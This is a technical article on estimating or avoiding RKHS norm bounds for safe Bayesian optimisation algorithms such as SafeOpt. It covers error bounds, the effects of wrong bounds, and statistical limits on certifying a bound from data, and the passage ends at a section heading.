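# Estimating or avoiding RKHS norm bounds for unknown functions

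## What is an RKHS norm bound, and why do safety guarantees need one?

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a collection of functions with a measure of size called the RKHS norm. The norm grows with a function's height and roughness. An RKHS norm bound, B, is a number that a user assumes is at least as large as the norm of an unknown function. Such bounds matter in machine learning and control engineering because they let users calculate limits on the function's values at unmeasured points from a few measurements.

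In safety work, RKHS norm bounds are mainly used for safe Bayesian optimisation, which means maximising an unknown function from few measurements while querying only inputs whose function value stays above a safety threshold. The input might be the settings of a robot's controller, and the function value how well the robot performs. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this problem and SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later ones build. The paper tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad input can cause a patient pain. Engineers have since run SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotary drives, a pendulum and a legged robot, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

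SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, it never queries an unsafe input, but the proof assumes B is known. Fiedler (2025), in *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control*, calls the need to know B in advance a "severe practical limitation". New methods still rely on a norm bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the user knows the norm of the objective and of every constraint. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the function separating safe from unsafe states has a bounded norm, and calls this a standard regularity condition.

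### Kernels, function spaces and norms

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function of two inputs that sets how strongly the values of the unknown function at those inputs are tied together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets the distance over which function values stay related. Matérn kernels, the other common family, also decay with distance but allow rougher functions. Every kernel must be symmetric, and the double sum of αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must never be negative for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers α₁, …, αₙ.

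That condition allows the double sum to serve as a squared length. With its second input fixed at xᵢ, the squared exponential kernel becomes a bump centred on xᵢ, written k(·, xᵢ). Scaled bumps add up to a function f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and its norm follows from

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The RKHS of the kernel contains all such finite sums and their limits. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Two such bumps far apart have a norm of about √2, and a hundred have a norm of about 10. The norm grows even though the maximum height and steepest slope stay nearly the same, because it accumulates over the whole domain.

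The space also has an inner product ⟨f, g⟩, the counterpart for functions of the dot product of two vectors, with ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. Its defining feature is the reproducing property:

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.

The value of f at x equals the inner product of f with the bump at x. An inner product is at most the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x). The same argument applied to the difference of two bumps gives |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·dₖ(x, x′), where dₖ(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). A bound on the norm therefore limits how large the function's values can be and how much they can change between two inputs.

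For kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, there is a second way to read the norm. A Fourier transform splits a function into oscillations of different frequencies ω. With f̂(ω) for the strength of each oscillation in f, and k̂(ω) for its strength in the kernel's own bump centred at zero, the norm of a function on the real line is

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω.

k̂(ω) is small at high frequencies, so dividing by it gives them a large weight in the squared norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the norm in this form as a generalised energy. With the squared exponential kernel, the weight grows as exp(ℓ²ω²/2), so an oscillation at ω = 5/ℓ adds about 270,000 times as much to the squared norm as an equally strong one near frequency zero. With Matérn kernels, the weight grows only as a power of ω.

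The RKHS norm of a function is hard to judge from its plot. For example, the function f(x) = exp(−x²/(2a²)) is a bump of height 1 and width a. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, the Fourier formula gives ‖f‖² = a² / (ℓ·√(2a² − ℓ²)). The norm is 1 at a = ℓ, 1.26 at a = 0.75ℓ, and 2.36 at a = 0.71ℓ. At a = 0.70ℓ the Fourier integral diverges, so the function is not in the RKHS, even though its plot looks almost the same as the one for a = 0.71ℓ.

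### The error bound without noise

Suppose that someone has measured f exactly at n different inputs x₁, …, xₙ and collected the values in a vector y. Many functions in the RKHS pass through these points. The one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm interpolant s. Let K be the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let v(x) be the vector with entries k(xᵢ, x). For kernels such as the squared exponential, K has an inverse, and

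s(x) = v(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,  ‖s‖² = yᵀ K⁻¹ y.

The power function measures how poorly the samples cover a given input:

P(x) = √(k(x, x) − v(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ v(x)).

It is the largest possible interpolation error at x for a function of norm 1. It equals zero at every sample and grows in the gaps between them. The error bound combines the two:

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

The proof starts from the error e = f − s, which is zero at every sample. By the reproducing property, e(x) = ⟨e, k(·, x)⟩. Subtracting multiples of the bumps k(·, xᵢ) from k(·, x) doesn't change this value, because ⟨e, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = e(xᵢ) = 0. So e(x) = ⟨e, g⟩ with g = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ), for any weights wᵢ. The weights w = K⁻¹v(x) minimize the norm of g, and the minimum is P(x). Cauchy–Schwarz then gives |e(x)| ≤ P(x)·‖e‖. The interpolant s is itself a sum of bumps at the sampled inputs, where e is zero, so ⟨e, s⟩ = 0. Since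 f = s + e, Pythagoras gives ‖e‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖s‖².

Everything on the right-hand side follows from the data except ‖f‖, so we need an upper bound B on it. Assuming only that f has some finite norm is not enough. With the weights above, the function g is zero at every sample and equals P(x)² at x, so adding a multiple c·g to f leaves the measurements unchanged but can change the value at x to anything. All of these altered functions have finite norms, and only a numerical bound on the norm rules some of them out. The functions s + c·g also meet the error bound with equality at x, so tightening it requires knowing something more about f.

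Suppose the only measurement is f(0) = 1, the safety threshold is 0, and the kernel is squared exponential. The lower limit s(x) − P(x)·√(B² − 1) stays at or above zero up to the distance ℓ·√(−ln(1 − 1/B²)) from the measured input. This distance shrinks as B grows, from 1.09ℓ for B = 1.2 to 0.54ℓ for B = 2 and 0.10ℓ for B = 10, and is close to ℓ/B when B is large. Someone who sets B = 1.2 when the true norm is 2 treats inputs as safe up to about twice the distance the measurement supports, and some functions of norm 2 that fit the measurement fall below zero within that extra distance.

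### The error bound with noise

Real measurements are noisy: yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ. The usual tool is then Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean function, here zero, and a kernel. Updating it with the data yields a posterior mean μ(x), which serves as the estimate of f, and a posterior standard deviation σ(x):

μ(x) = v(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

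σ(x)² = k(x, x) − v(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ v(x)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance the user sets. As λ shrinks to zero, μ becomes the minimum-norm interpolant s and σ becomes the power function P.

Taken at face value, a GP supports a Bayesian guarantee, whose probability is also taken over functions drawn from the assumed prior. SafeOpt aims at a frequentist guarantee. There is one fixed unknown function, and probability covers only the measurement noise. For this purpose μ and σ are just computed quantities, and the user needs a multiplier β such that |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) holds at every input and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − δ. A multiplier that a computer can evaluate, and that Fiedler and colleagues recommend for SafeOpt, is

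β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)^(1/2) / δ)).

- B is the norm bound, so ‖f‖ ≤ B.
- R limits the noise. Each εᵢ must be R-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- λ, I and K are as above, with K built from all the inputs measured so far.
- det is the determinant, a single number that summarises a matrix. It grows with each measurement, and grows faster when the inputs lie far apart.
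- δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts.

The two terms of β account for two sources of error. The first is smoothing, since λ would keep μ from passing exactly through the data even if the measurements were perfect. The inner-product argument from the noise-free case limits this error to ‖f‖·σ(x). The term with R covers the error that measurement noise causes in μ. It holds for all steps at once, even when an algorithm uses earlier noisy results to choose each new input. Textbook confidence intervals for a fixed set of inputs do not allow for this dependence.

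The determinant should be raised to the power 1/2, though published versions differ on this. The proof averages an exponential expression over a normal distribution, and the integral contributes the determinant to the power −1/2, which becomes +1/2 inside the logarithm. The preprint by Fiedler and colleagues omits the power in the formula but rewrites the expression under the root as ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ, which is correct only if the power is present. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a form that agrees with the power 1/2. Omitting the power does not harm safety, because the determinant is at least 1 and the error band only becomes wider than necessary.

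The formula is a large improvement on the one in the original SafeOpt paper, which used intervals μ ± √βₜ·σ with βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ·log³(t/δ). Here t counts the steps, γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about the function, and B bounds the squared norm. With k(x, x) = 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this older formula multiplies σ by about 260 at the first step, even if B is zero. In the same setting, with R = 0.1, the newer multiplier after one measurement is B + 3.7, where B bounds the norm itself. For a function of norm 10, the norm bound then accounts for most of the error band.

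σ(x) depends on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured values. If f is much rougher than B allows, surprising values therefore do not widen the band through σ. Information about how rough f may be has to be supplied separately, through B.

### How SafeOpt decides what it may query

SafeOpt works on a finite list of candidate inputs. The user supplies a safety threshold h, at least one input known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the function can change per unit of distance. Each round runs as follows.

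1. For every candidate x, the algorithm computes the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that candidate. The result has a lower end lo(x) and an upper end up(x).
2. A candidate x′ joins the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies lo(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two. Even if the function takes its lowest plausible value at x and falls as steeply as L permits, it is still above the threshold at x′.
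3. Within the safe set, the algorithm marks the inputs that could still be the maximum, and those whose measurement could make the safe set larger if the result were favourable.
4. It queries the marked input with the widest interval and updates the GP.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best value it can reach safely. B affects lo(x) through β. Other versions depend more on B. Some drop the Lipschitz constant and accept any input with lo(x) ≥ h, so safety depends only on the confidence interval. Tokmak and colleagues use the earlier inequality for changes in f to replace L·d(x, x′) in the second step with B·dₖ(x, x′), so B sets both the width of the intervals and how far the algorithm may extrapolate.

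If B is too small, lo(x) can exceed the true value f(x), and an unsafe input can enter the safe set. No later step checks for this. Because the first step intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, once an interval misses f(x), every later interval for x misses it too.

### What a wrong bound does in practice

Most users never choose B. They set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that this often voids the guarantee while still producing cautious behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no SafeOpt implementation before theirs that had done otherwise. To test a constant β, they generated 100 random functions of norm exactly 10 from a squared exponential kernel, drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. On average, it failed to do so for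 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the mean, so how often the constant fails depends heavily on the function.

A band that misses the function somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe query, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They again used 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs on each. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, computed the Lipschitz constant from the function on a fine grid and added 10%, and set δ to 0.01. Because they had built the functions, they knew the norm exactly, which no user of a real system does, and could give the algorithm a bound that was too small, correct or too large.

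| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 (constant) | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With δ = 0.01, a frequentist guarantee allows at most 1% failures for each function with a norm of at most B. The average failure rate for B = 2.5 is 0.859%, but an average below 1% doesn't show that the guarantee holds, because the limit applies to each function separately and a user has only one. On the worst of the hundred functions, 1,338 of 10,000 runs queried an unsafe input. Tokmak and colleagues show in a small example how an underestimated norm leads to such failures. The intervals no longer contain the function, and after a few steps the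 algorithm queries a point below the threshold.

With the correct bound, no run violated the threshold, but almost a third never moved from their starting points. The guarantee has to hold for every function of norm 10, including ones much harder to explore safely than the function being tested, so it can restrict exploration even when B is exact. Final performance measures how far the best value found lies above the threshold, as a share of what was possible. It falls less than the number of stuck runs might suggest, because a run that never moves is still credited with the value at its starting point, and the experiment took its starting points from the safe region around the maximum.

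If B is set large enough, the algorithm stays safe only because it never certifies a new input. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, one measurement at the starting input leaves σ at about 0.1. The norm bound alone then contributes 0.25 to the half-width of the interval if B = 2.5, 1.0 if B = 10, and 2.0 if B = 20. To certify any new input, the algorithm needs the lower end of the interval to be above the threshold by some margin. If the function's value at the starting input is not that far above the threshold, the safe set does not grow. Measuring the same input again helps slowly, since the interval narrows only with the square root of the number of repetitions. Measurements are also limited, because in these applications each one is an experiment on hardware or on a patient, and the experiments here allowed only 20 steps.

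A user also cannot tell when B is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues remark that it is unclear what "very conservative" would mean for this quantity. For example, the norm of the bump from earlier climbs from 1.26 to infinity as its width shrinks from 0.75 to 0.70 length scales. A user who doubles a guess therefore has no grounds for thinking that the result bounds the true norm. The measurements cannot show that B is large enough either, because the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is only a lower bound on the norm of f, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out.

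B is also meaningful only for a particular kernel. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 3/2 and one input dimension, a kind often used in robotics, the Fourier formula shows that quadrupling the length scale can multiply the norm of the same function by up to eight. A bound of 10 that was correct for the original kernel may then be far too small. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a Matérn kernel with four times the true length scale and left B at 10, safety violations recurred.

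Users can't set B by trial and error either, because SafeOpt is meant for systems where even one unsafe query does damage. B has to be right before the first measurement. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all, and propose an algorithm that relies instead on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise.

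## Can measurements show that a norm bound is large enough?

No finite number of exact measurements can prove that a norm bound B is large enough, although they can prove that it is too small. Both facts follow from the geometry of the minimum-norm interpolant s.

### The interpolant's norm is a lower bound

The interpolant s is the orthogonal projection of the unknown function f onto the subspace of weighted sums of the bumps at the sampled inputs. Projecting a function this way never increases its norm, so ‖s‖, which the user can compute from the data, is at most ‖f‖.

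Suppose the user then measures f at a new input z, and the value differs from the prediction s(z) by Δ. The function g from the noise-free error bound is zero at every sample, equals P(z)² at z and has norm P(z). The new interpolant is therefore s + (Δ/P(z)²)·g. Because g is orthogonal to s, the squared norms add up:

‖s_new‖² = ‖s‖² + Δ²/P(z)².

The lower bound never falls as points are added. It rises most when a new value is far from the prediction at an input where the earlier samples allow only a small error. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues obtain the same term in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) by splitting the inverse of the kernel matrix.

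If ‖s‖ exceeds B, no function of norm B or less passes through the data, so B is too small. If ‖s‖ is at most B, at least one function within the bound fits the data, namely s, but the true function may still have a norm larger than B.

The definition of the norm also lets measurements refute a bound but not confirm it. A function f lies in the RKHS exactly when a single number C is at least as large as the norms of its interpolants over all finite sets of points, and ‖f‖ is the smallest such C. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) relies on an equivalent condition. Its lemma implies that ‖f‖ ≤ B exactly when B²k(x, x′) − f(x)f(x′) is itself a kernel. Both conditions involve every finite set of inputs, so one failing set rules out B, but infinitely many sets remain unchecked after one passes. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas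 of this type and concluded that they generally provide only lower bounds when used numerically.

A function outside the RKHS has no finite norm, and the norms of its interpolants grow without limit as the samples get denser. Gamboa and Roustant (2025), in *Non-asymptotic confidence regions on RKHS. The Paley-Wiener and standard Sobolev space cases*, give a formula that shows this growth for a kernel whose squared norm on the interval from 0 to 1 is the integral of f² + f′². The interpolant's squared norm is a weighted sum of the squared measurements, plus the squared difference between each pair of neighbouring measurements divided by sinh(h), where h is the gap between the two inputs. A jump of height 1 between neighbouring samples adds about 5 to the squared norm if they are 0.2 apart, 50 if they are 0.02 apart, and 500 if they are 0.002 apart.

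*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* describes such growth as easy to detect. But a steep continuous ramp that climbs by 1 between two neighbouring samples produces the same data as a jump there. The ramp's norm is finite, but the growth levels off only once the samples are closer together than the ramp is wide.

For the same reason, a lower bound that has stopped rising is weak evidence that a norm bound is large enough. Scharnhorst and colleagues built a function from 25 squared exponential bumps and sampled it at 80 random inputs. The lower bound reached nearly the full norm after about 40 samples, and a few samples at the peaks and valleys were enough to capture over 90% of it. They knew the full norm only because they had built the function. For an unknown function, they advise multiplying the lower bound by a safety factor based on expert knowledge, and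 state that this offers no hard guarantee. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (2020) also assumes that an upper bound is available and illustrates how to estimate it from exact evaluations. Later methods extrapolate the rising norms instead of using a safety factor.

### The price of an unseen dip

The formula for a new measurement also gives the least that a feature missed by the samples can add to the squared norm. Any function that passes through the data and differs from s by Δ at an unsampled input z has squared norm at least ‖s‖² + Δ²/P(z)². The function s + (Δ/P(z)²)·g has exactly this squared norm, so it has the smallest norm of all such functions.

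For example, let k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|), with samples 0.2 apart and z midway between two of them. For this kernel, only the two neighbouring samples affect P(z):

P(z)² = 1 − 2e^(−0.2)/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.0997.

The dip of depth 1 with the smallest norm therefore adds 1/0.0997, or about 10, to the squared norm. It is almost triangular, with sides of slope about 10, and is zero outside the gap between the two samples. If ‖s‖ = 1, the function with the dip has norm √11, about 3.3.

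Suppose that s(z) is exactly 1 above the safety threshold. With B = 3, the error bound allows f(z) to be at most 0.89 below s(z), so z counts as safe. With B = 4, it allows 1.22, so z does not count as safe. Both values of B are consistent with every measurement, so whether z counts as safe depends on which one the user chooses. Any B below about 3.3 rules out a dip below the threshold at z by assumption alone.

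Measuring at z would show whether this dip exists. If it does, the squared norm of the interpolant rises from 1 to 11, which refutes B = 3. But in safe optimisation, that measurement is the unsafe query that B was supposed to prevent. Some algorithms increase B after a refutation, but this protects only later queries.

Denser sampling increases the norm a function needs to dip between samples, but that norm stays finite. At a spacing of 0.02, a dip of depth 1 adds about 100 to the squared norm, so the function needs a norm of about 10. At a spacing of 0.002, which takes ten times as many samples, it needs a norm of about 32, only about √10 times as much.

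How much a dip adds to the squared norm also depends on the kernel. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1 and only the same two neighbouring samples, P(z)² is about 0.00005. A dip of depth 1 then adds about 20,000 to the squared norm, so even B = 100 rules it out. The measurements are the same as before, so the user has excluded the dip by choosing a kernel that gives such narrow features a very large norm.

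### Sampling at random

Random sampling can produce an upper bound that holds with a stated probability, if the user already knows enough about f. Gamboa and Roustant draw n inputs independently from the whole domain and measure both f and its slope f′ exactly. With their kernel, ‖f‖² is the average of f² + f′² over the domain, so the average over the samples estimates it. They also assume a known number b that f² + f′² never exceeds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of bounded random quantities strays from its expected value, then gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

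‖f‖² ≤ (sample average of f² + f′²) + b·√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For 100 samples and α = 0.05, the last term is about 0.12b. However, a user who knows b already knows, before taking any samples, that ‖f‖² ≤ b, because an average can't exceed the largest value. The samples can make this bound much tighter, but b guarantees that an upper bound exists. The method also needs samples from the whole domain, including the unsafe part, which a safe optimisation algorithm can't visit.

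Gamboa and Roustant also treat the case in which f contains no frequencies above a known limit. For the matching kernel, the squared norm is the integral of f², so the user does not need to know about slopes. The user must instead know a cap on |f| and a limit on how much of the function lies outside the sampled interval. These two numbers again bound the norm before any measurement.

### What noise changes

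With noisy measurements, ‖s‖ is no longer a lower bound on ‖f‖. The interpolant s fits the measurement errors too, and errors that differ between neighbouring inputs tend to make it rougher, which increases its norm. If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance v, they add v times the trace of K⁻¹ to the expected value of ‖s‖².

In another example with the same exponential kernel, f is zero everywhere and the measurement errors have standard deviation 0.1. Interpolating six evenly spaced samples between 0 and 1 gives a function with an expected squared norm of about 0.26. With 51 samples, the expected squared norm is about 25, so the norm is around 5 although the true norm is zero. A user who ignored the noise would wrongly reject B = 4, and collecting more data would make the mistake worse.

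The posterior mean μ of a Gaussian process smooths the data, so its norm is always smaller than that of the interpolant of the same data, and a large noise setting λ pushes μ towards zero. The norm of μ isn't a reliable lower bound on the norm of f either. Suppose that f is a single bump of height 1, so that its norm is 1, and a measurement at the peak gives 1.2. With λ = 0.01, μ has norm 1.19, which is larger than the norm of f.

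To recover a valid lower bound, the user has to assume something about the noise. Scharnhorst and colleagues assume that no measurement error exceeds a known number δ̄. They compute the function of smallest norm that passes within δ̄ of every measurement. The true function also passes within δ̄ of them all, so its norm is at least as large. In the single-bump example with δ̄ = 0.2, this lower bound is exactly 1.

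If the smallest norm that fits the data exceeds the norm bound B, then B is too small or some error was larger than the error bound δ̄, and the norm alone can't show which. Two measurements at the same input that differ by more than 2δ̄ show that δ̄ is too small, whatever B is. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) treats the noise as a second unknown function with its own kernel and known norm bound, and makes no assumption about the distribution or independence of the errors. Its framework doesn't allow repeated measurements at one input, so this check is unavailable there.

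If the noise is unbounded, as with normally distributed errors, a refutation holds only with some probability. Research on this setting has narrowed the error bands but has not removed the need for B. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (November 2026) still assumes that ‖f‖ ≤ B and that the errors are sub-Gaussian.

### Confidence bands when the smoothness is unknown

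Noise can also hide small features at inputs that the user has sampled. Statisticians have studied how much this affects confidence bands, which are intervals around an estimate that should contain the whole function with probability at least 1 − α. They usually describe smoothness with Hölder classes rather than RKHS norms. For a smoothness q between 0 and 1, the Hölder class contains the functions with |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ M·|x − x′|^q. For larger q, a similar condition applies to a derivative. M plays the role of B.

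If q and M are known, the width of the best possible band shrinks in proportion to (ln n / n)^(q/(2q+1)) as the number of samples n grows. A band is adaptive if it shrinks at the best rate for the function being estimated without the user specifying q. It is honest if, beyond some sample size that is the same for every function in the class, the coverage probability is close to 1 − α or higher.

Low proved in 1997 that a confidence band can't both be honest and adapt its width to the function's smoothness. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) states the result for two smoothness levels. If a band is honest over the rougher class, its width on the smoother class exceeds the best rate by a factor that grows without limit as the sample size increases. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that the band can shrink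 only at the rate for the roughest functions allowed. If the smoothness q could be 1 or 2, halving the width takes about 8 times as many samples even when q is 2, ignoring logarithms. It would take about 5.7 times as many if q were known to be 2.

Estimates don't have this problem. Known methods achieve the best accuracy for the function's true smoothness without needing that smoothness as an input. But the user can't tell from the data how accurate the resulting estimate is.

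Hoffmann and Nickl's proof uses a noisy version of the unseen dip. They compare a flat function with many copies of it, each with one small bump in a different place. The flat function belongs to the smooth class, but the copies belong only to the rough one. If the truth is flat, an adaptive band is narrower than the height of a bump, so a user could test for bumps by checking whether the band contains any of the copies. This test's probabilities of a false alarm and a missed bump would add up to at most 2α. But when the bumps are small and could be in many places, these probabilities add up to nearly 1 or more for every test. For α below 0.5 this is a contradiction, so no such band exists.

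Hoffmann and Nickl also consider the case closest to an unknown B, in which q is known and M is not. For q below 1, the width of an honest band must grow with a power of M. A band that works for every M at the best rate would need a reliable estimate of M, and they note that such an estimate is impossible over the full class without further assumptions.

Adaptive bands do exist for two smoothness levels and a known M if they don't have to be honest. Such a band eventually covers each fixed function with the right probability, but the number of samples this takes depends on the function, so a user who doesn't know the function can't tell whether they have enough data.

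The limits are weaker if the confidence set only has to control the average squared error over the domain. In that case, *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (2026) shows that adaptive sets exist without extra conditions if the largest possible smoothness is at most twice the smallest. It still assumes the radius, its counterpart of M, is known. *Adaptive confidence sets in L^2* (2011) aims to adapt to the radius too, for probability densities with a limited maximum height. However, average error is a poor measure of safety, because a triangular dip of depth 1 and width 0.002 changes the root-mean-square value over a unit interval by less than 0.03.

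These theorems are about Hölder classes and large samples, so they don't translate directly into a number for an RKHS norm. Liu (2023), *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, proves a related result for kernels. In a setting similar to Bayesian optimisation, an algorithm chooses its own inputs and tries to minimise its regret, the total shortfall from the maximum. No algorithm can achieve the best regret simultaneously in two RKHSs whose kernels differ in smoothness. This is a limit on performance rather than safety, but it shows that unknown smoothness can worsen regret even when the algorithm chooses its inputs.

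### Self-similarity

Statisticians make honest adaptive bands possible by excluding the functions that prevent them. Hoffmann and Nickl remove from the rough class every function that is too close to the smooth class for a test to distinguish it from the smooth functions. This is enough when there are finitely many smoothness levels and M is known, and the required distance shrinks as the sample grows.

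Self-similarity is a stronger condition that also works for a continuous range of smoothness. It assumes that a function's roughness at large scales, which can be estimated from data, indicates its roughness at scales too small to observe. According to *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016), Picard and Tribouley used such a condition in 2000 for confidence intervals at single points, and Giné and Nickl extended the approach to whole confidence bands in 2010.

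*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) makes this precise with wavelets, which split a function into small waves. The waves at level j are about 2^(−j) wide. After a rescaling that depends on q, the largest coefficient across all levels is the function's Hölder norm, which M bounds. A function is self-similar if, for every level j, the largest rescaled coefficient between levels j and ρj is at least ηM. The user chooses ρ, a whole number, and η, a number between 0 and 1.

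This condition turns a measured lower bound on M into an upper bound. If the coarse levels must contain at least the fraction η of M, then M is at most the coarse-scale norm divided by η. With η = 0.1 and a coarse-scale norm of 2, M is at most 20, plus an allowance for noise. Bull uses this calculation to build bands that are honest for all self-similar functions, whatever their M, and shrink at the best rate. The factor 1/η serves the same purpose as the safety factor of Scharnhorst and colleagues, but a stated assumption about f justifies it. By analogy, ruling out the dip in the earlier example, which raised the norm from 1 to 3.3, would require η above about 0.3.

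Bull also shows that the condition can hardly be weakened. If ρ grows without limit at finer levels, however slowly, adaptive bands over a continuous range of smoothness are impossible, even if M is known and the bands need not be honest.

Bull proves that a function is self-similar for some η and ρ with probability 1 if its wavelet coefficients are random, independent and uniformly distributed up to their permitted maximum. For a similar random function, Hoffmann and Nickl show that the detail finer than level j is smaller than a fraction η of its natural scale with probability at most η raised to the power 2^j, which is one in 100 million for η = 0.1 and j = 3. Both results depend on random coefficients of comparable strength at every scale. A robot's performance might be nearly constant over most controller settings and drop steeply where the robot loses its balance. Functions like this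 matter most for safety, but they don't look like typical draws from these distributions.

The user must also choose η before seeing the data. Armstrong proves that a more cautious (smaller) η widens the band in proportion to η^(−1/(2q+1)), and that no method can avoid this by estimating η. For q = 1, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the band about twice as wide. If q is known and M lies below some maximum M_max, the width is at least proportional to min(M/η, M_max)^(1/(2q+1)). Making η very small therefore gains little over assuming M_max.

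Self-similarity replaces an assumption about M with one about η. Armstrong points out that η doesn't depend on the function's scale, so changing the function's units changes M and B but not η. This may make η easier to carry over from one system to another. Bull suggests setting η and ρ from knowledge of the application or by convention, as people do with the 95% confidence level, but leaves open whether this is suitable in practice. A user who picks a 95% level accepts a stated failure rate, whereas setting η too large voids the guarantee and leaves the failure rate unknown.

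## Can the bound be calculated from what is already known about the function?

For the simplest kernels on an interval, a user who knows how high and how steep a function can get can calculate a valid norm bound B by hand. Smoother kernels and functions of several inputs also require limits on higher derivatives, which engineers seldom have. A published formula that calculates a bound from only the function's largest value is false.

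### What the known formulas require

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed formulas for the RKHS norm but knew of no way to derive a concrete upper bound from realistic assumptions in non-trivial cases. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem "largely unsolved", and *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable bound that is not overly conservative as an open problem. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives new error bounds but still assumes that the user knows B.

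The formulas from the previous section work for any kernel, but they involve every finite set of inputs, so an upper bound would require the function's exact values everywhere. However, if the user knows that f is a sum of finitely many bumps αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) of height |αᵢ|, the norm is at most the sum of the |αᵢ|. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* notes that a general function in the RKHS doesn't have this form.

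Mercer's theorem applies to continuous kernels on a closed and bounded domain. It splits the kernel into a series,

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ λⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′).

The φⱼ are fixed functions that typically oscillate faster as j grows, and the eigenvalues λⱼ are positive numbers that shrink towards zero. If f = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ, then

‖f‖² = Σⱼ wⱼ² / λⱼ.

To bound this sum, the user must know how fast the coefficients wⱼ shrink compared with the eigenvalues λⱼ for every j. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that dividing by λⱼ inflates the contribution of high frequencies. For example, if λⱼ is one millionth, a coefficient of 0.01 barely changes the function but adds 100 to its squared norm. The eigenvalues also depend on kernel parameters such as the length scale, which users typically don't know in advance, according to *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process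 Regression* (2021).

The Fourier integral requires similar knowledge, a limit on the strength of every frequency in f. It also requires a function defined on the whole space, but the user cares about f only on a bounded domain. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) uses a rule that relates the two norms: the norm on the domain is the smallest norm of any function on the whole space that agrees with f on the domain. The norm of any such extension is therefore an upper bound, but the user has to construct an extension and know a limit on the strength of its frequencies.

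Sobolev spaces describe functions by the size of their derivatives, which is closer to what an engineer might know. In d dimensions, the RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν contains the same functions as the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2, and the two norms differ by at most constant factors. If this order is a whole number m, these are the functions whose derivatives up to order m are square-integrable.

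### A case that works

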